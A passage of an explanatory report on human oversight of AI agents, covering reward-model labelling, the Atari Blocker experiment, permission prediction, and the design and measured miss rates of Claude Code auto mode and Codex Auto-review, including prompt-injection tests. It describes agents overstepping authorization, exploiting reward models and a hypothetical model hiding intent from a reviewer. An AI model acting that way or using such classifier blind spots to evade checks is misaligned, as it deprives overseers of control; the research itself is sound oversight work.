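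The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a separate reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it to filter the remaining millions of pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with both this model and either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. After filtering, 26 million pairs remained.

Humans fully checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final set, or under 2%. The real number may be much lower, because the team had fewer than 20 annotators and produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, those annotations would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000. The best model trained on the full set has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model was nearly nine times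 as large and averaged 73.8.

The small human share accounted for most of the improvement in a test of a single round. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a further test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those with guidelines, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2.

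Liu and colleagues also measured how often each method reproduced the human-checked labels:

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the people who made the human-checked labels had also used language models. Annotators followed the guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preference, and they discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues accept that this may miss minority preferences. They also could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on millions of pairs, so their poor result for fully automatic labelling may no longer hold.

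### Whose judgment AI labels carry

In the Skywork project, people checked individual cases. When a model labels pairs using only written principles, it is less clear that the labels still reflect human judgment.

One argument that the model's labels still reuse human judgment is that people decide what they want once, when they write the principles, and the model then applies that decision millions of times. Coyne calls this role extension, because the labels extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider. Written principles may even convey those views better than hired annotators do. Annotators often receive only a vague instruction to prefer harmless answers, and in an early Anthropic project crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The public can also inspect written principles, and people other than the developers can choose them.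 In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, the principles are selected by an outside body chosen to be representative.

The opposing case starts from how the principles are applied. A principle that forbids harm does not define harm, so the labelling model has to supply the meaning. Coyne agrees that this part of the judgment comes from the text the model learned from before anyone gave it principles. That text has a persistent influence. In experiments described in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models trained on identical data but started from different language models still differed systematically in the values they favoured. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as consistent but high in bias. Averaging removes noise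 but not bias, as with Goldberg's clinicians. The same work relays a criticism that some gains credited to AI feedback may come from using a much stronger model as the labeller. The agent would then be learning from that model's abilities, whatever the principles contributed.

The finding about values inherited from the starting model applies to reward models in general, including those trained on human labels, so it also weakens the contrast between the two kinds of label. How much human judgment a model's labels carry depends largely on how much the written rule or principle leaves the model to decide. For the "old-exports" folder, a rule that every deletion on the shared drive needs a ticket leaves almost nothing to decide. Under a principle of respecting other people's property, the model must decide whether an abandoned folder still belongs to anyone, and the people who wrote the principle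 might have decided differently.

A developer can partly measure how much the labels depend on the model rather than its written instructions by labelling the same cases with two models under one set of instructions, and with one model under two sets. If changing the model alters more labels than changing the instructions does, much of the judgment comes from the model. The test cannot reveal a bias that both models share, so it does not replace asking the overseer about some of the cases.

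### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a good agent

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning pairs that people have judged but the model has not seen in training. Lai and colleagues tested how misleading this measure can be by training the same agent against two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The agent trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B had also given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

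Across all the judges used for training, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained agent's average performance, depending on the benchmark. The share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of judges, several of which the team had trained itself, and one collapse can greatly affect a correlation among so few. On HelpSteer3, the judges' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, so differences in accuracy could explain little of the variation in performance.

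Larger differences in accuracy do seem to matter. Liu and colleagues used four of their own reward models to train an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B. Before this training, the agent averaged 33.2 on four tests of conversation and instruction following.

| Reward model | Score on the original RewardBench | Average on seven benchmarks | Agent's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
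| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The average over seven benchmarks ranks the reward models in the same order as the agents they trained. The original RewardBench alone does not, and the first reward model made the agent worse despite scoring 93.1 on it. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it covers only four models from a single developer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. It found that accuracy strongly predicted results in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the best of several finished answers, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on the training setup.

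One reason is that training exploits specific weaknesses in the reward model, which an average score over fixed pairs can hide. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an agent trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. How easily a reward model could be exploited in this way mattered more than its RewardBench score.

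Another reason is that accuracy counts every error equally. Misranking two answers that the agent almost never gives does little harm, but overrating one that it gives often can ruin the training run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that weight errors by their effect on training. Across three families of models, these measures usually predicted the trained agent's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead changes the test cases, testing how well reward models predict the preferences of particular individuals. It reports that its scores match the quality of trained agents more closely than those of other benchmarks. No benchmark yet replaces a trial run in which developers train an agent against the reward model and have people judge its output.

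## Approval predictors that allow or block actions

An approval predictor's false-negative rate is the share of actions the overseer would have stopped that the predictor lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of actions the overseer would have allowed that the predictor blocks. A predictor can bring the first rate to zero by blocking every action and the second by blocking none, so neither rate means much without the other.

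### Learning from a person who blocks bad moves

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the first full experiment with a learned approval predictor. They wanted an agent to learn a game without ever taking an action that its overseer considered unacceptable. Reinforcement learning alone can't do this, because the agent finds out that an action is bad by trying it. In their scheme, a person watches every move the agent proposes. If a move would cause a catastrophe, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.

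No real harm is possible in an Atari game, so Saunders and colleagues defined one catastrophe for each of three games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level. The overseer can avert each catastrophe with a single move at the last moment, so overseeing requires no skill at the game.

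Two of the researchers acted as overseer for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down to a speed they could follow. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen image and the proposed move whether the human would have intervened. The Blocker gave each move a score and blocked any move that scored above a chosen threshold. The researchers could start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stopped many harmless moves, then raise it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker replaced the human overseer for the next 12 to 24 hours of play, at full speed.

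Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker worked equally well on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing agents without blocking their actions. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because agents that had avoided the forbidden zone for a long time got no reminders that it was bad, and forgot. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of moving into the zone kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. Attempts to enter the zone stopped entirely only when the researchers switched off both the learning and the randomness in the agent's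 choices. Good behaviour so far is therefore a poor reason to remove the approval predictor from an agent that is still learning.

The method worked less well in Road Runner. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level instead of facing the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a position on the screen that the Blocker misjudged and went back to dying for points. The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames in the training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained Blocker cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about one every 10,000 frames, compared with 0.005 per frame for an agent without oversight. Because such a small correction helped so much, labeling mistakes had probably caused much of the problem.

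### Why a safer agent is harder to oversee by imitation

The human time that this method takes is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the predictor needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

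ρ was that low only because a new agent constantly makes mistakes. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, after about 200,000 frames, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that was already so careful, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock, to teach this simple rule.

Even a simple rule can be hard to learn from overseeing a safe agent, because the overseer refuses very little and a predictor can't learn which actions to block from approvals alone. Agents that learn faster can make this worse, since they stop taking bad actions before the overseer has labelled enough of them. Some dangers also appear only far into a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where a fall from a ledge kills the player, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million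 frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. They concluded that their method, as built, would not scale.

Refusals are also rare for coding agents, so collecting enough of them to train a predictor would take many hours of human review. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the reviewing model denied 7, or about one in 1,430. If a human reviewer refused the same actions, needed ten seconds for each decision, and had to supply 120 refusals, checking every action would take about 477 hours. Only 720 of the actions left the sandbox, and checking only actions of that kind would take about 34 hours. Even that estimate is optimistic, because 120 examples were enough for one forbidden strip of a Pong screen, and commands can do damage in far more ways.

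Saunders and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, calling the person only when the agent nears danger. They noted that the rule for deciding when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. They also suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early in training, perhaps in a simulation, which lowers ρ. Asking overseers to explain why an action is catastrophic might lower N. Large language models have since changed N more than any of these remedies. A model trained on thousands of database manuals needs no labelled examples to recognize that a command erases a table, but it does need some way to determine whether this user wanted the table erased.

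### Predicting one user's permissions

Researchers studying smartphone privacy took up that question before coding agents existed. Phones usually ask for permission the first time an app requests data such as the user's location, and apply the answer from then on. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested how often this stored answer is still right. They gave 131 people a modified version of Android for an average of 32 days. Apps made a sensitive request about every six seconds, so asking about each one was impractical. Once a day, the phone picked a recent request and asked whether the user would have allowed it. Participants said they would have refused 60% of these requests.

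People's first answers matched their later answers about 84% of the time overall. Just over half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and reusing their first answer was right 93% of the time. The other participants' decisions depended on circumstances, such as whether the app was open on the screen, and reusing their first answer was right only 64% of the time.

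Wijesekera and colleagues then trained models on the participants' answers. A model that used people's habits, such as how they locked their screens and browsed the web, did no better than the stored answer. A model that used each person's past refusals in similar situations reached a median accuracy of 92%, but only 75% for people whose decisions varied. The full design acts on a prediction only when the model is confident and otherwise asks the user. The paper gives this design's accuracy as 95% in one place and 96.8% in another. Much of the overall accuracy comes from people who answer every request the same way, and almost any method would predict their answers. The participants also knew that their answers would not affect the phone, so they lost nothing by refusing.

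AI agents make the task harder because nobody can list in advance the kinds of data they will request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share with which tool, such as a social security number with a tax program. For each new request, a language model predicted the person's decision from their earlier decisions, some personal facts, and the confident predictions of a second model that looked for users with similar histories.

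| Earlier requests with known answers | Accuracy | Share of unwanted requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A few answers from the user therefore helped a great deal. However, people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the model without any history. But that program would also have granted every unwanted request, whereas the model granted fewer than a third of them. For a permission system, granting fewer unwanted requests matters more than the small difference in accuracy.

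A developer can reduce errors by acting only on confident predictions. Wu and colleagues reached 94.4% accuracy this way, but on only 25.9% of requests, which leaves the user to answer the other three quarters. Accuracy also varied widely between users. The model was right every time for about one user in eight, but only 49% of the time for one user who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

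The test was also easier than real use would be. Participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only. More than half the time they chose one of the one-time answers, and the researchers excluded those cases because they gave no lasting rule to predict. These were presumably the requests that people least wanted a machine to decide. Some answers were also based on mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time, and a predictor trained on such answers would learn to share it too.

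### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed five commercial agents and a total of 21 research papers and open-source systems. It found that the commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control the guardrails. Of these guardrails, Claude Code's auto mode is the one its developer has described in the most detail.

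Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review, as does any command that matches a narrow rule the user has set. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

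The classifier is a language model with written instructions, and it works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model processes the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by the agents of Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of benign actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%. Only the small fraction of actions blocked in the first stage go through the slower, more expensive reasoning.

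The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the output for such instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any. In tests, a classifier that received everything was worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. One that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Because the chosen classifier doesn't receive command output, it can't check whether an agent that tries to cancel a job the user never named looked the name up or made it up.

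The classifier's instructions combine a fixed template with a policy that the user's organization can edit. The policy lists which systems are trusted, what to block and what to exempt. It comes with more than twenty block rules, such as rules against mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off security logs. The template governs how the classifier interprets the user's intent. A user authorizes only what the request covers, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. Similarly, the programmer who asked for free disk space has not authorized the deletion of "old-exports", so the classifier should block it. Blocking it would match the answer the programmer would give when attentive, though the same programmer would have clicked yes when tired.

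When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a wrong block usually leads to one extra attempt. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This limit guards against an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but not against wrong approvals, because only blocks count toward it.

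Wrong approvals were more common than wrong blocks. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what its user had authorized. That is about nine misses, so the rate is only approximate. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6%. Adding the second stage removes nearly all of the needless interruptions but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

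In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code) as permission for a forced overwrite of the shared history, or it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. These are mistakes about what a particular person would allow, which Wu and colleagues' model tried to learn from that person's earlier answers.

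Most of the later changes give the classifier more facts. It now receives information on whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions that these results do not give a miss rate for ordinary use. The added facts come from the system itself, not from the agent's account of its actions, so they need not let that account sway the classifier, which the original design prevented.

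Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide approvals, became the default on individual and team plans in August and then on every plan with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings file cannot turn the mode on, so downloading someone else's code does not enable it.

Besides its study of paid testers, Anthropic supported the change with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm on the scale of deleting production data. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Anthropic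 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Auto-review covers only requests to leave the Codex sandbox, such as requests to make a blocked network connection or edit files outside the permitted folders. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, it denied 7. The agent then found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

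OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the agent's visible messages and the output of earlier commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing context as long as it changes nothing. The command output lets the reviewer check where a job's name came from, but also exposes it to any hostile text in that output. Anthropic's tests favoured withholding this material, but they used Anthropic's own model and prompt, and OpenAI has published no similar comparison.

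| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Main material for the decision | User's messages and the agent's commands | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and command output |
| Stops the agent after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of real actions by employees' agents | 0.9% of requests on real internal traffic |
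| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last row does not show that Auto-review is the safer product, because OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones, and neither company has published results on the other's set. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on, which is again the problem of a high ρ. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

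Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, in which the agent reads text written to make it act against its user. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the agents. Without any reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

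### Written policy in place of past answers

Both products apply a written policy and infer the user's intent from the current conversation. Unlike the Blocker and the models of phone users, they are not described in published accounts as training on each user's past answers. A user who has refused every forced overwrite for a year gets the same judgment as a new user, unless that preference appears in the policy or the conversation. Nor does a year of approving everything make the predictor more permissive.

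Users can still correct individual decisions. In Codex, a user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer then reviews the action again with the approval as evidence, but OpenAI notes that it may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The approval does not carry over to similar actions later. Neither company describes a way to learn from such corrections, so developers who wanted one would have to build it.

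Researchers have also trained approval predictors for coding agents, but on the standards of people other than the agent's own overseer. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to allow an action, send the agent back with advice, or pause for a human. GPT-5.5 supplied most of the labels under human guidelines, and human auditors rejected a quarter of the proposed interventions. During training, a larger model with access to the outcome of each recorded session guided the small models, which had to decide without that information.

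On held-out cases from the same dataset, the smaller predictor scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights the three decisions equally, while the best untrained method with the same base model scored 30. On failed coding sessions from another source, it identified the exact step that caused the failure only 9.8% of the time, though no alternative of its size exceeded 4%. Zhao and colleagues trained their predictors to help the agent finish its task, which an agent can do through unauthorized actions such as deleting someone else's folder, so the labels provide little information about authorization.

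### An independent test on ambiguous requests

Anthropic's tests showed that auto mode makes mistakes about consent, and an independent study tested this weakness. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The wording ranged from a precise order to a remark that some old job "could use attention". Each simulated system contained items that the user had authorized the agent to touch, alongside very similar ones that belonged to someone else or to another environment. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which items were authorized.

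The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| | Unsafe actions | Let through | Safe actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |

The 81% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The misses include 51 unsafe edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. Some of those files represented live jobs and stored data in the test, so an ordinary edit could do the same damage as a command. The gap would presumably be smaller in projects that hold only source code. The second row covers only actions that the classifier reviewed. The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so over the whole test it did not distinguish between them. The mix of tasks explains some of this, since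 13 of the 22 safe actions it blocked came from restarting services, where only 4 of the 44 actions were unsafe.

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. One classifier could produce both results, because a miss rate is an average over the dangerous actions in a test. For example, a hypothetical classifier that misses 10% of blatant oversteps and 80% of ambiguous ones would have a miss rate of 17% if one case in ten were ambiguous, and 80% if every case were. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real work, while Ji and colleagues built theirs to sit on the boundary of what the user had authorized. Anthropic's set is also biased, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed, which may well be harder to catch.

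The two tests also apply different standards. The fixed rule counts it as safe for an agent to cancel the right job after a vague hint. Under Anthropic's policy, the classifier should not treat a hint as an order, so auto mode may have been working as designed in some of the 22 wrong blocks. A language model labelled the individual actions, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. The test also predates the changes Anthropic announced in August, and nobody has published a repeat of it.

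Ji and colleagues also ran the requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely this way, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. In the spring of 2026, then, auto mode was a small improvement on no oversight for ambiguous maintenance work. It was still some way from replacing a careful person, and Anthropic had never claimed that it was a substitute for one.

More evidence about what a command does may help with part of the problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the environment and gives the approver a short summary of the effects. In one case, the user had asked for a database update that auto mode allowed. The trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes because the update also deleted three tables. The approver blocked it, and the agent made a backup and ran only the part the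 user needed. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the evidence, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. A trial run shows only the effects that the copy reproduces, which may exclude messages to outside services. The approver must also still decide whether the user agreed to those effects, and most of the misses Anthropic examined came from that judgment.

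## How many fresh human answers are needed

A developer who plans to pay for human answers has to decide how many to buy, when to collect them during the agent's training, and which of the agent's outputs to ask about. Published reductions in the number of answers often result from several of these decisions together. A method may need only a tenth of the usual answers because it collects them later, chooses better cases, or makes an unrelated change to how the agent trains, so a developer who copies only one part may see little of the gain.

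### Why stored answers lose value

Suppose an overseer likes thorough answers but dislikes any over 300 words. The starting agent writes between 50 and 200 words, and the overseer nearly always picks the longer answer. A reward model trained on 10,000 such choices learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the agent to 400 words and later to 800, and its score keeps rising. The 10,000 choices are still accurate, but collecting ten times as many from the starting agent wouldn't have helped, because none would involve an answer longer than 200 words.

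This is case shift, and the training itself causes it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the problem can persist even with unlimited labels on the starting agent's outputs. A reward model can't match human judgment everywhere, so fitting favours accuracy on the outputs that are common in its data over accuracy on rare ones. When training the agent makes those rare outputs common, the reward model is no longer the best fit, and the agent may never reach the behaviour the overseer would like most.

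Stored answers lose value only as fast as the agent's outputs change. Most are still useful after a light update, but a long training run can make them misleading before the run ends.

### Early experiments in games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing the agents the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one. They answered 5,500 queries for each Atari game. Each query had two clips of 25 time steps, for a total of 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in the agent's training. The paper's general figure is under 1%, although the figure in the conference version's abstract is about 0.1%.

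Each query took a person three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, about 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. Their conclusion holds for judgments anyone can make in a few seconds, but not for those that need an expert.

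The team collected 500 comparisons of an untrained Atari agent's behaviour, then let the labelling rate fall to half its starting value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. It collected labels faster early on because a poor initial reward model could permanently misdirect the agent, and it continued collecting them because the agent kept reaching new situations that the early labels didn't cover. The reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of an Atari run it had dropped nearly half of the labels it had received.

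Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start, using a program in place of people to answer according to the true game score. The results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Its reward model had captured only part of the game, presumably because a beginner loses many points and wins few. The failure came from the timing of the labels, since their number was about the same as in the successful runs.

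*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of human labels. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before training, and the shorter schedules had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. Some agents also started from demonstrations, recordings of a person playing. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

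In two games that are hard to explore, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from labels alone. In a third, Hero, extra labels did not help without demonstrations. An agent that never gets far produces clips that look much the same, so the reward model learns very little from choices between them, however many are made. Demonstrations took the agent to parts of the game where such choices were more informative, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Most labels in these experiments also came from the game score, although people provided them in some runs.

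### Weekly refreshes for a chat assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons of helpfulness for an early assistant. The first 44,000 were comparisons of outputs from the starting model. Another 52,000 were of outputs that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. The last 22,000 were of outputs from agents already trained against a reward model. Anthropic replaced those agents roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new agent on all of them.

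To separate freshness from quantity, the team compared two agents whose reward models were trained on equally large datasets. One dataset held the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs, and the other held about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the agent whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

This supports collecting answers as the agent changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because another third of the mixed data came from the best-of-16 stage. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for reasons unrelated to the agent.

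Fresh answers were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices on 74% of test comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from the best-of-16 stage and 67% of those from the trained agents. As an agent improves, its outputs differ less in quality, so the reward model probably learns less from each new answer. Training also makes an agent's outputs more alike, which Anthropic partly countered by showing crowdworkers several versions of the agent at once.

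### A tenfold saving in simulation

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared four ways of collecting choices for a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Outputs in each query | Updates to the reward model and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random outputs of the starting agent | After all the choices are in |
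| Periodic | Two random outputs of the latest agent | Every 25,600 choices, retraining both from the start |
| Online | Two random outputs of the current agent | After every 64 choices |
| Uncertainty-guided | The pair, out of 16 outputs of the current agent, on which the reward model is least certain | After every 64 choices |

All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on choosing informative queries had reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of 2 to 5, on a narrower range of prompts.

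The tenfold saving comes from more than timing and selection. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain number of updates, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Its online methods also trained the agent on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 outputs, while the offline method used random pairs. The team deliberately left out some of the detail others would need to reproduce the results.

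A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, answered all the queries in place of people and also judged the finished agents. Asghari and colleagues argue that its choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people, because it is much larger than the models that had to learn from it. But it follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so its preferences are never circular, and fatigue doesn't affect its answers. An agent that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would also have counted as an improvement.

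The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving, with 1 million choices matching 1 billion offline. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting agent after n choices,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

and extended both curves. The offline curve has to hold up to 5,000 times as many choices as the 200,000 in the main comparison. The result also depends heavily on the exponents b. To get from a 10-fold saving at 20,000 choices to a 1,000-fold saving at 1 million, the exponent for the uncertainty-guided method must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold. The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, though only for simulated overseers.

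### Training until the reward model fails

Some judgments are expensive because only an expert can make them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to train on such judgments without asking the expert about every output. In one task, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger language models stood in for the expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the plans. The judge wrote a detailed critique of an output and then scored it out of 100.

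The reward model was a copy of the agent's starting model, instructed to grade. The agent trained against it until over-optimization set in, meaning the expert's rating began to fall as training continued. The researchers then paused training, collected expert critiques of the agent's current outputs, updated the reward model and resumed. Stopping in time mattered because they found over-optimization difficult to reverse.

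Success was measured as the share each method closed of the gap between the untrained agent's expert score and its score after training directly on expert grades. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans, and it took on the order of 100,000 grades.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, with the expert deciding only when to stop | 8% of the gap | 39% |
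| Updating the reward model's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the reward model on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning it on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

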